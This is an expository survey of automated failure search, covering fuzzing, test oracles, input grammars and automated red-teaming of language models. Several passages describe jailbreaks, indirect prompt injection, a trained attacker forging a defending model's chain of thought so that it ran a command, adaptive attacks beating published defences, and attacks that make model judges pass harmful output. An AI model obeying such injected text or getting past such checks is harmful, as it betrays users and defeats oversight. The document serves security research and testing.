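# Automated search for unanticipated failure classes in software and AI

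## How automated failure search works and what counts as a new failure class

Automated failure search uses programs to find faults in software, processors, communication protocols and AI models. It tries very many inputs and checks what each one does to the target, the system under test, rather than working through a list of faults written beforehand. The best-known form is fuzzing, which runs a target on large numbers of generated inputs and checks each run for failure. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) adds the condition that the possible inputs must include some that the target does not expect. Model checkers work on a mathematical description of a system and step through the states it can reach. Automated red-teaming systems attack AI models.

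*SoK*, a review of 52 hardware fuzzers (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, has helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. These totals don't distinguish new kinds of failure from further examples of known ones.

### The search loop

Most modern fuzzers run a version of the same loop. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, alters it, runs the target on it and checks whether the run failed. If the altered input looks promising, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.

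The generator produces inputs. It often starts with a seed corpus, which is a set of existing inputs such as a few valid PDF files, and mutates these by overwriting bytes or splicing two files together. Other generators build inputs from a grammar, a set of rules for what an input may look like. The oracle determines whether a run counts as a failure, and it can be as crude as a check for whether the program crashed. Guidance is the signal used to choose which inputs to build on. The budget is the time, computation and human effort that the search may use.

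Guidance and the oracle are easy to confuse because both depend on the result of a run. An input that causes no failure can still be worth keeping to guide the search, because it got further into the program than any earlier input.

A weakness in any one part can make the whole search fail, which Abarajithan and colleagues sum up as "you find what you seek". They point out that a failure the oracle does not check for goes undetected, however often the search triggers it. If the generator cannot express an input, no guidance will produce it. Guidance that rewards behaviour unrelated to the failure can yield steady, measurable progress without finding any failures.

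In software, the search is usually guided by code coverage, a record of which parts of the program a run reached. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, inserts code into the target to record which jumps a run makes between blocks of code and roughly how often it makes each one. If a mutated file causes a jump that no earlier file caused, or repeats a known jump a markedly different number of times, AFL++ adds the file to its corpus.

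### A length field, step by step

In a made-up image format, each file is six bytes long. The first four bytes must be four fixed letters, which the program reading the file checks one at a time. The fifth byte is a length field, *n*, and the sixth is a shade of grey. The program writes the shade *n* times into an array with room for 64 entries, but the programmer forgot to check that *n* is at most 64. Any file with the right letters and a fifth byte between 65 and 255 therefore makes the program write past the end of the array. The oracle is a memory checker that stops the program when this happens.

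A generator that writes random six-byte files has to produce all four correct letters and a bad length in the same file. The chance is (1/256)⁴ × 191/256, or about one in 5.8 billion per file.

Now suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from six zero bytes and overwrites one randomly chosen byte with a random value on each try. There are 6 × 256 = 1,536 equally likely changes, so it takes about 1,536 tries on average to get the first letter right. The program then rejects the file at the second check instead of the first, so the run has made a new jump and the fuzzer saves the file. Starting from that file, it needs about 1,536 more tries to get the second letter, and the same again for each remaining letter in the header. Once the header is correct, one try in six changes the length byte, and 191 of its 256 possible values overrun the array, so triggering the bug takes about eight more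 tries. The total is roughly 6,150 runs if the fuzzer always works from its newest file. Real fuzzers need more because they spread their effort over the whole corpus, but coverage guidance took over because it reduces the search from billions of runs to thousands.

Coverage helps with the header only if the program checks the letters separately. If it compares all four in a single step, a file with three correct letters follows the same path as a file with none.

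Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL, the forerunner of AFL++, showed the same process on a real program in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test a utility that expects JPEG images. AFL soon found the correct first byte, kept that file because it triggered a new code path, and then found the second byte. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, and with no prior information about image files, it produced its first valid picture, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. Zalewski also noted that the method fails on some checks, such as when a program compares part of its input with a fixed password in a single step.

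### From line noise to language models

Fuzzing began as unguided random testing. In the late 1980s, a researcher was logged on to his workstation from home during a storm when rain caused stray characters on the phone line. He was surprised that they crashed ordinary programs. To investigate, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters. They fed its output to 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX and counted a failure only when a utility crashed or hung. On each system where they tested a broad set of utilities, between 24 and 33 percent failed.

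Later fuzzers differ mainly in how much information they collect about the target. Manès and colleagues call Miller's kind black-box because it uses only the target's inputs and outputs. White-box fuzzing, a term from 2007, analyses the program's internals to determine which inputs lead to which paths, but each run takes a lot of computation. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL collect only partial information, such as coverage, which lets them test inputs faster. Grammar-based generation developed alongside these methods for targets, such as compilers, that immediately reject most random input.

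Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, by hand or automatically, to find its failures. The name comes from US military simulations in the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats (*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, 2024). The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes "unforeseen" behaviours among those red-teaming is meant to find.

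People wrote the attacks at first. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public set of 38,961 of them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the job using the same parts as a fuzzer. One language model generated questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answered them, and a classifier trained to detect offensive language served as the oracle. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7 percent. In another version, the researchers also used the classifier's score to guide the search, as the reward for training the model that wrote the questions.

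OpenAI later trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to find attacks on a web-browsing agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which learns by playing against a population of defending models that train at the same time. As the defenders get better at resisting its attacks, the attacker has to find different ones. Outside OpenAI, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender, updating them in turn.

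Much of this work concerns two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model past its own restrictions, for example by using a role-play story to obtain dangerous instructions. Prompt injection works because an AI application mixes text from people it should obey with text from people it should not. The attacker writes instructions into the untrusted text, and the model follows them. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a web page, document or email that the model reads during a task.

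### Instances, variants and failure classes

A failure class is a set of failures that share one mechanism, so that a defence aimed at that mechanism covers them all but defences against earlier mechanisms do not. An instance is a single failure in a known class. A variant is a new form of a known class that gets past the defences built for earlier forms.

The UNIX crashes include all three. Many utilities wrote past the end of an array. One of them, tsort, read words of any length into 50-character arrays, and its crash is an instance of a class that programmers already knew well. The equation processor eqn also reached outside an array, because it read certain characters as negative numbers and used them to compute a table position. This crash is a variant, since a programmer who guards only against positions that are too high will miss one below zero, while checking both limits prevents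 it.

The random generator also produced the string `!o%8f`, which made the command shell csh crash while printing an error message about it. Csh had passed the user's text to a printing function as a template, where "%8f" means "print a number", but no number had been supplied. Checking csh's own arrays would not have prevented the crash. The fix was to use a simpler printing function that does not interpret its text. By the test of mechanism and defence, this was a separate failure class.

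Suppose an AI agent searches the web for its user, finds a result containing a plain instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, and obeys. This is an instance of prompt injection. Developers have responded by training models to rank system and user instructions above anything that arrives through a tool. GPT-Red got around this by writing a search result that imitated the defending model's own chain of thought, including an invented policy and reasoning about it. Wallace and colleagues report that the defending model treated the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command. This looks like a variant of prompt injection, because a model that reliably ranked search results below its user's wishes, whatever the results looked like, would have ignored the fake reasoning too. A jailbreak needs no third-party text, so shielding an agent from such text doesn't protect it from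 jailbreaks, and jailbreaks and prompt injection are better treated as separate classes.

People disagree about where one failure class ends and another begins. Someone could argue that mistaking foreign text for one's own reasoning is a separate mechanism with its own remedy, and so treat the GPT-Red attack as a new class. Miller and colleagues gave the eqn bug its own category but noted that it might be a subcase of the array errors. Jailbreaks have caused a longer argument. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. His test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison faulted an earlier NIST taxonomy for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection.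 NIST's 2025 glossary instead defines jailbreaks and direct prompt injections each as a kind of "direct prompting attack".

Every discovery in the following sections still gets a grade on this three-step scale. The grade depends on whether a defence aimed at the known mechanism, and not just at its known forms, would have stopped the new failure.

### Who made the discovery

Calling a discovery automated can hide a lot of human work. If an engineer suspects a particular leak and writes a check for it, a tool that then triggers the leak has found an instance of a failure the engineer had already anticipated. For each discovery, it therefore helps to ask who chose the property to check, who defined the search space, and who recognised the result as new.

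For the csh crash, people chose the property to check (no crashes or hangs) and the space to search (streams of random characters of various lengths). Neither choice had anything to do with printing templates, so the automated search found the crashing string without being directed toward that kind of bug. Miller and colleagues then read the source code, worked out the cause and wrote a second string by hand that made csh print spaces seemingly without end. They considered the bug perhaps one of their most interesting errors and classified it under "interaction effects". Security researchers did not treat the same mistake as a general class of vulnerability, the format-string bug, until about a decade later. Attackers could use such bugs to take over programs.

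With GPT-Red, OpenAI chose the attacker's goals, such as stealing simulated private data. OpenAI also restricted where it could place an attack, typically to a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and gave no reward for attacks that broke the rules. The attacker could choose its own wording within those limits, and it learned to forge the defender's thoughts during training. The researchers themselves identified that attack as novel.

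### What a clean search result is worth

Searches often find no failures, and people take comfort from that. Manès and colleagues note that auditors and open-source developers use fuzzing partly to give users some assurance about a piece of software. This is partly reasonable, because a program that has survived a billion hostile inputs is probably sturdier than an untested one. But the result holds only for the oracle, generator and budget used, and people tend to omit those conditions when they summarize it as "we tested it and it's fine". Perez and colleagues included such a condition when they wrote that if no test case draws a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

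The UNIX experiments show that passing one kind of test is little guarantee of passing another. IBM's AIX 1.1 had been through commercial product testing, but random characters still crashed or hung 12 of the 49 utilities that Miller's group tried on it. In a 1995 follow-up study, Miller, Koski and colleagues could not crash any of the network services or X-Window servers they tested. But when they simulated a computer running out of memory in the same study, almost half of the programs they tested this way crashed.

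Claims about AI defences have fared worse. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The attackers needed only a more persistent search within known failure classes. Passing a standard test is also weaker evidence of robustness once every new model passes it. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026.

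A new failure class weakens assurance from earlier testing more than a new instance or variant does. After a new instance, developers fix one bug and the rest of the evidence remains valid. A new variant shows that some defence was narrower than its builders thought. With a new class, earlier searches may never have produced the inputs that trigger it, or may have produced them but used an oracle that didn't flag the failure. In either case, a billion clean runs provide no more evidence about the new class than ten would. A new class also casts doubt on programs other than the one where it was found. Once format-string bugs were a known class, any C program that passed outside text to a printing function as a template had to be rechecked, however many random characters it had handled without failing.

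## Test oracles: which failures a search can recognise

An older version of `regex`, a Rust library for text search, returned the wrong match for some patterns. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text `zabb`, it reported `b`, although the pattern matches the whole of `zabb`. The library didn't crash or hang, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes could produce this input many times and discard it each time without detecting the wrong answer.

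The oracle problem is that, for most inputs, nobody has written down what correct behaviour is. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) took up the regex case after another programmer said that a generic fuzzer had missed the bug because it lacked an oracle. His main advice is to compare the program's output with a known right answer, for instance from a slower but simpler implementation. His small fuzzer found a different bug in the same version of the library, and then the one he was after. He concedes that this is weak evidence because he knew which bug he wanted, though he had not been looking for the other one.

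### Crashes and sanitizers

A crash is the easiest oracle to use, because the operating system reports it and the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for. The same check therefore works across different programs, which is useful in a search for new failure classes. Miller's group used it to find the csh printing bug. But it misses every failure that leaves the program running.

Sanitizers let a search recognise more failures. A sanitizer is a set of checks, built into a program by the compiler, that stops the program as soon as it breaks a particular rule, even if it would otherwise have kept running. The memory checker in the made-up image format example was a sanitizer. The best-known example of why sanitizers are useful is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, when a large share of the web's servers relied on that library.

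OpenSSL supported a "heartbeat" message, which one computer sends to check that the other end of a connection is still there. The sender supplies some data and a two-byte field giving its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the length field against the amount of data it had received. If a request contained one byte of data but gave the length as 65,535, the server would copy that byte and roughly 64 kilobytes of whatever followed it in memory into the reply. That memory could include passwords and private encryption keys.

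A fuzzer that detects only crashes would usually have recorded a normal run. The memory after the request generally belonged to the same program, so the operating system allowed the read and the server sent a well-formed reply.

AddressSanitizer, which already existed while the bug was live, makes the same read detectable. It keeps a map of which bytes the program may use and places forbidden bytes around each block of memory the program requests. The compiler adds a check of that map before each read and write, and the tool replaces the standard copying function with one that checks the whole range to be copied. When the heartbeat code tries to copy past the end of its block, the check finds forbidden bytes and the program halts with an error report. The leak, previously silent, now causes a crash that any fuzzer can recognise. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck rediscovered Heartbleed by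 running AFL on OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, using no knowledge of the heartbeat message.

The sanitizer still doesn't check the rule that OpenSSL broke, which was to return only what the sender sent. AddressSanitizer checks whether the program stays inside an allocated block of memory. OpenSSL stored incoming messages in a buffer of about 17 kilobytes, so a request that carried one byte but claimed to carry 1,000 would leak data from earlier messages in that buffer without triggering an error. Nearly three quarters of the values that fit in the length field break both rules, so the difference hardly slows a fuzzer down in this case.

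Heartbleed read past the end of a buffer, a known class of bug that AddressSanitizer was built to catch. Other sanitizers look for the use of uninitialised memory, or for two threads changing the same data at once. In each case, people chose what to look for long before the search began.

### Comparing one answer with another

A compiler that translates a program wrongly usually gives no sign of it. Differential testing can detect such errors by giving the same input to two implementations and treating any disagreement as a possible failure. For compilers, the input is a randomly generated program. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, explain why that program must be free of undefined behaviour, meaning code for which the language prescribes no result. Two correct compilers may treat such code differently, and the oracle would then report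 bugs that don't exist. Missed bugs are harder to notice than these false alarms, because if both compilers make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the test passes.

An oracle is itself software, so it can raise false alarms or miss real failures. Regehr and Livinskii tested Alive2, a tool that tries to prove whether a compiler's optimisation preserves the meaning of a function. They could find false alarms by reading the errors it reported. To find missed failures, they needed pairs of functions that were known to behave differently, so they generated a random function, changed it slightly, ran both versions and kept only the pairs whose results differed. Alive2 should reject every such pair.

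Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, built test cases around a known answer in much the same way. His program reads a food journal and lists foods that might be causing the user's symptoms. Nobody knows the right list for a real journal, so he invented journals in which he had already decided what caused the symptoms. This method can only test situations that somebody thought to invent.

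Metamorphic testing checks a relation between runs, so it needs neither a second implementation nor a known answer. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x) for every x, so a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still run the function on 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the results. The test misses errors that preserve the relation, so a broken sine function that always returns zero passes on every input. HTTP Terminator, a tool for finding web attacks, also uses a check that works without a specification of the right response.

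### Stated properties

Someone who knows what a program should do can write that down as a rule and search for violations. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should satisfy, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Sanitizers check some of the universal properties. Program-specific properties have to come from someone who understands the program, or from documents that such a person wrote.

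Security researchers are paying more attention to specific oracles. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, attributes this to memory-safe languages such as Rust, which rule out many older errors. In a case study, he builds oracles for site isolation, a browser defence that keeps websites in separate processes. A leakage contract serves a similar purpose for processors by specifying what a chip may reveal through side effects such as timing.

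It is easy to write a rule that is too weak. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) introduces property-based testing with a test that runs a sorting function on random lists and checks that no element of the result is larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass this test, but it would fail if the test also checked that the output contains the same elements as the input.

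A formal proof does not depend on which inputs a search tries, but it still depends on the rule. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs in the process. Each proof covers only the properties it states. The blog post *who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing an implementation of the compression library zlib, verified in the proof language Lean, exposed a buffer overflow outside the proof's coverage, in the Lean runtime that supports the verified program.

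### What hardware fuzzers check

Hardware designers can't rely on crashes to reveal faults, because a faulty chip design rarely crashes the simulator that runs it. Abarajithan and colleagues sorted the oracles in their 52 hardware fuzzers into four families.

| Oracle family | Uses | What it compares | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 21 | The design's results with those of a separate model of correct behaviour | Leaks and timing effects that leave the results unchanged |
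| Specialised model | 8 | A run with a model of one concern, such as information flow | Faults outside that concern |
| Differential or relational | 11 | Two runs, implementations or internal states with each other | Faults that affect both sides equally |
| Property or runtime checker | 13 | A run with assertions, monitors or sanitizer rules | Behaviour for which nobody wrote a rule |

The 53 uses come from 44 fuzzers because some combine families. Two more leave failure detection to the user or to an outside checker. The other six have no pass/fail oracle and report only how much of the design they exercised, so they can't detect a failure however good their inputs are.

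Fuzzers with the same goal can detect different failures, so one may miss a bug that another reports. The survey compares three that look for secrets leaking when a processor runs instructions ahead of time and then discards them. One relies partly on timing differences between runs, another tracks how secret data spreads, and the third counts a leak only if it affects instruction timing. For tests on known bugs, Abarajithan and colleagues therefore recommend recording whether the search reached the faulty code, triggered the fault and detected it. These records distinguish a generator that fails to trigger the fault from an oracle that fails to detect it.

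They also write that engineers must define in the oracle every class of failure they intend to find. This is somewhat too strong when the goal is to discover new failure classes. The engineers define a symptom, such as a mismatch with the reference model, and a mechanism that nobody foresaw can still produce it. The csh bug was found this way.

### Twenty-one logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measured how much difference knowing the relevant invariant makes to finding logic bugs. Invariants are the implicit rules for how software should work, and a logic bug, in the post's usage, is behaviour that conflicts with them. For a compression library, one invariant is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

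*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment on 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched source code but not the patch. In the blind trials the model had to work out the invariant for itself, and in the informed trials the researchers supplied it. Each method had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The grader was a differential oracle, which counted a bug as rediscovered if any input produced a different output or return value in the patched and unpatched versions.

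The team compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, suggests what might go wrong and tests each suggestion. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show step by step that the code obeys a rule, and a step that doesn't hold points to a bug. In the other two methods, the model assists an older tool, either a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as unknowns and solves for values that would break a condition.

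| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports 13 bugs for symbolic execution with the rule. The model noticed these bugs while reading the source code during the trial, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

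For the two methods based on reading code, the main obstacle was not knowing the rule. The model had to submit an input that triggered the bug, and once it knew the rule, it did this for 20 or 21 of the 21 bugs. So it could construct nearly all the inputs, and in the blind trials it mostly failed to realise that there was a bug to trigger. The comparison is imperfect because a rule also hints at which part of the code to examine.

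Fuzzing barely benefited from the rule. A fuzzer needs the rule as a check it can run, and then it has to reach an input that fails the check. The totals don't show which step went wrong. The symbolic execution engine confirmed two of the 13 bugs that the model had already identified, which suggests that turning a suspected bug into a working input is hard for the older tools.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, which makes fuzzing more effective by using rules to guide the search as well as to recognise failures. A language model infers invariants and writes them into the source code as assertions, and a fuzzer is then rewarded for progress towards violating a particular assertion. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34 to 370 percent more bugs than leading AI agents.

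Ordinary fuzzing works much better on bugs that do give a signal. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two systems that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. From April to September 2026, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix and the AI system BigSleep found 45. Only about a quarter of the reported bugs overlapped, although further experiments put the theoretical overlap nearer 60 percent. Not every alarm was a confirmed failure, since many of the 178 reports that Fuzzilli had filed as vulnerabilities were duplicates or needed no action.

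Twenty-one known bugs from four projects are too few to rank code review above proofs on a blind score of 11 to 8. Newer models find more (Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by blind code review, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15), but Antipov notes that they have also memorised some of the old bugs. More fundamentally, such a benchmark can include only failures that someone has already recognised. The researchers could supply the broken rule only because people had already explained and patched every bug in the set, and the grader needed the patch.

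The same project also looked for unknown bugs. In old versions of the target projects, Antipov reports, the models found 316 bugs beyond the 21. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and the researchers are reporting the other 127. Separate searches turned up more serious flaws:

- In macOS, any local user could take ownership of system files and gain full control of the machine.
- The Linux component that checks small programs before the kernel runs them had more than a hundred errors. One, present since 2020, wrongly applied the rule that a pointer is never null to a 32-bit comparison and let a dangerous memory read through.
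- In Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module, an attacker could swap the firmware between the check and the loading.

These finds are valuable, but those with a clear mechanism seem to belong to known failure classes. Apple attributed the macOS bug to a race condition, and programmers have known for decades about attacks that change a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

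### When a model infers the rule

If a shortage of rules limits the search, a language model might supply many more. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties the code should satisfy, writes tests that try to break them with random inputs, and examines each failure before reporting a bug. In one case, it tested the rule that samples from the Wald distribution can't be negative and found that the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative ones. A rounding problem caused the error, and NumPy's maintainers accepted the researchers' fix.

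Across 100 packages, the agent filed 984 bug reports for about $5,500. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent to be both valid and worth reporting. That is a false-positive rate of 44 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30.2 to 57.8 percent. The false-positive rate for all 984 may well be higher, since the researchers drew the sample from the top 80 percent of the model's ranking. After they improved the ranking, 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports were valid.

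Some false positives arose because the agent misread what the code was for. It reported that a function in the package dateutil returned dates for Easter that weren't Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Human reviewers also disagreed about which reports were valid. Their initial agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a later round, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to check high-priority reports, which took an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any report that even one expert was unsure about.

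The agent chose the individual properties, but its instructions limited it to those with explicit support in the code's documentation, comments or use by other code. It therefore automatically checks a program against its developers' stated intentions, and is poorly suited to finding failures that don't violate any of them.

### Harm has no crash signal

A chatbot runs the same way when it gives a harmful answer as when it gives a good one. Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on the setting. A paragraph about poisons might be fine in a toxicology course but not in reply to someone planning a murder. The oracle therefore has to be a person or a model trained to imitate people's judgments.

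In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected to starting a search with a ready-made classifier. If a classifier can already identify the bad outputs, they argued, a developer could use it to filter them, and red-teaming adds little. They proposed defining failure during the search instead. The team first samples a wide range of the target model's outputs. People then label these, choosing the categories as they go, and the team trains a classifier on the labels. Finally, the team uses reinforcement learning to train a second model to write prompts that lead the target to produce outputs the classifier marks as failures.

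In their main experiment, the researchers looked for false statements by an early version of GPT-3. After reading its outputs, they found that the labels "true" and "false" were not enough, because many sentences were opinions, vague or obscure. They added a third label, "neither", and had contractors label 20,000 statements according to common knowledge. The two people who labelled each statement agreed 60.5 percent of the time.

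The resulting attacks raised the share of replies that the classifier marked false from 30 to 74 percent, mostly with prompts about American politics. As a control, the team repeated the search with a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The share marked false rose from 61 to 95 percent, but the replies showed no apparent tendency to be false. They were often toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, so the search had found prompts whose replies the oracle misclassified. A classifier trained on labels from ChatGPT failed in the same way.

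The control is more convincing than the 74 percent result. That figure comes from the same classifier that guided the search, and on held-out examples the classifier correctly identified only 44 percent of false statements. Many of the replies printed in the paper are closer to gibberish than to misinformation. Casper and colleagues also knew from the start that they were looking for falsehoods. The exploration refined that idea, and they left cases where the searcher has no prior notion of the failure to future work.

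### How model judges err

Most large-scale red-teaming now uses a language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges against 6,642 human labels, on replies that five kinds of attack had drawn from four open-weight models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. The sample therefore left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, and it can't be used to estimate how often harmful replies go unnoticed.

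False alarms are especially harmful in a search because it makes so many attempts. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent. The attack would then almost always count as a success, even against a model that never complied. The study found that Best-of-N gains disproportionately from such errors, and it recommends multiplying each attack success rate by the share of the judge's alarms that people confirm.

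*SARSteer* (2025) proposes a defence for models that take audio input. To check its judge, people labelled 500 replies as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe replies and missed three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. The low number of misses is reassuring only for ordinary replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which attacks on the judges made them pass every harmful output as safe.

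A judge's accuracy also varies with the subject and the wording. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that small changes in formatting or phrasing could undermine verdicts, and that no judge configuration tested was consistently reliable.

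A search for new kinds of harm needs a judge that can apply a new definition of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges by changing the definition of safety or adding information about the context. The judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the definition or context differed from what they already treated as unsafe. A judge may therefore keep applying its old standard even after someone adds a new kind of harm to its instructions.

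## Grammars, seed inputs and diversity descriptors: which failures a search can reach

Even a perfect oracle can't detect a failure if the search never produces an input that triggers it. The generator's rules may exclude that input, or the generator may be so unlikely to produce it that the search budget runs out first. Abarajithan and colleagues call these two limits expressibility and reachability. More computing time or better guidance can help the search find an unlikely input, but not one that the rules exclude.

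### A calculator with two bugs

Suppose a fuzzer tests a calculator with inputs built from this grammar, in which a vertical bar means "or":

```
expression → number | ( expression ) | expression + expression
number     → digit | digit number
digit      → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

The generator starts with "expression" and keeps replacing each name with one of its alternatives until only characters are left. It can produce `7`, `(31)` or `(4+20)+5`.

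The calculator has two bugs. One is that it searches for a closing bracket without stopping at the end of the text, so `(1+2` makes it read memory it shouldn't. The grammar only adds brackets in pairs, so it can never produce this input. Groce, van Tonder and colleagues (2022) warn in *Making No-Fuss Compiler Fuzzing Effective* that grammar-based fuzzing of compilers can likewise miss bugs that only ungrammatical code triggers.

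The calculator also stores the digits of each number in an array with 40 places, so a number with 41 or more digits overruns it. The grammar allows such numbers, but a generator that chooses evenly between the two rules for "number" has to choose the longer rule 40 times in a row to produce one. The chance of that is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. If the generator chooses the longer rule nine times out of ten, the chance rises to 0.9⁴⁰, or about one in 68. Tuning the probabilities therefore lets the search reach the overrun in practice, but it can't produce `(1+2`, which requires a change to the grammar.

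The harness, the code that passes each input to the target, can also prevent a search from finding some failures. Abarajithan and colleagues give the example of a crossbar, a chip component that connects several senders to several receivers. If the harness never sends two requests at once, the search cannot expose a failure that occurs when requests conflict. Removing all structure from the inputs also limits the search, because the target then rejects most of them before they reach interesting code.

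### What Csmith and LangFuzz left out

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a strict generator that writes random C programs for differential testing. Each program must have a single correct result, but the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour that could prevent this. Csmith builds each program from a grammar for part of the language, analyses the code as it goes, and discards any piece that might violate this requirement.

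Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in the LLVM compiler and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

The version of Csmith in that study did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so it could not find bugs in the translation of floating-point arithmetic. It also could not find bugs that only invalid programs trigger. The team deliberately left out variations such as extra parentheses, which a compiler's early stages remove, because they wanted to test the middle stages, which optimise the code. They admit that Csmith is rather poor at finding places where a compiler departs from the language standard.

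About 10 percent of the programs Csmith generates apparently never finish. Its developers could easily have restricted it to programs that do, but they chose not to because programs that finish cannot reveal a compiler bug that makes an endless program stop. They found bugs of this kind.

Csmith's developers also put a lot of effort into which bugs it could reach, tuning 80 probabilities by hand. In a test of program size, they found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, far longer than the tests people usually write. Adding Csmith's random programs to the existing test suites of GCC and LLVM did not significantly improve code coverage, yet Csmith found bugs that those suites had missed. Apparently, many of these bugs were in compiler code that the suites already ran, but triggering them took an unusual combination of features.

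JavaScript interpreters pose a similar problem, because a grammar describes only part of what makes a program valid. For example, some languages require a program to declare a variable before using it, which the grammar doesn't capture (The Fuzzing Book, *Fuzzing with Input Fragments*). Holler, Herzig and Zeller (2012), in *Fuzzing with Code Fragments*, addressed this by combining a grammar with pieces of existing code, some of it from programs that had triggered bugs before. Their tool, LangFuzz, found 105 new severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter within three months, and 18 new crashes in the PHP interpreter. According to The Fuzzing Book, it later reached a total of more than 2,600 bugs found in JavaScript interpreters.

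LangFuzz uses old bug-triggering programs as seeds, so its search starts close to known failures. This is a very effective way to find more bugs, but it probably favours new instances and variants of old failures. If a failure needs a construct that none of the fragments contains, LangFuzz has to produce it from the grammar alone. Because it is designed to generate valid programs, it also tends to miss failures that need invalid ones.

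### Two overflows that years of fuzzing missed

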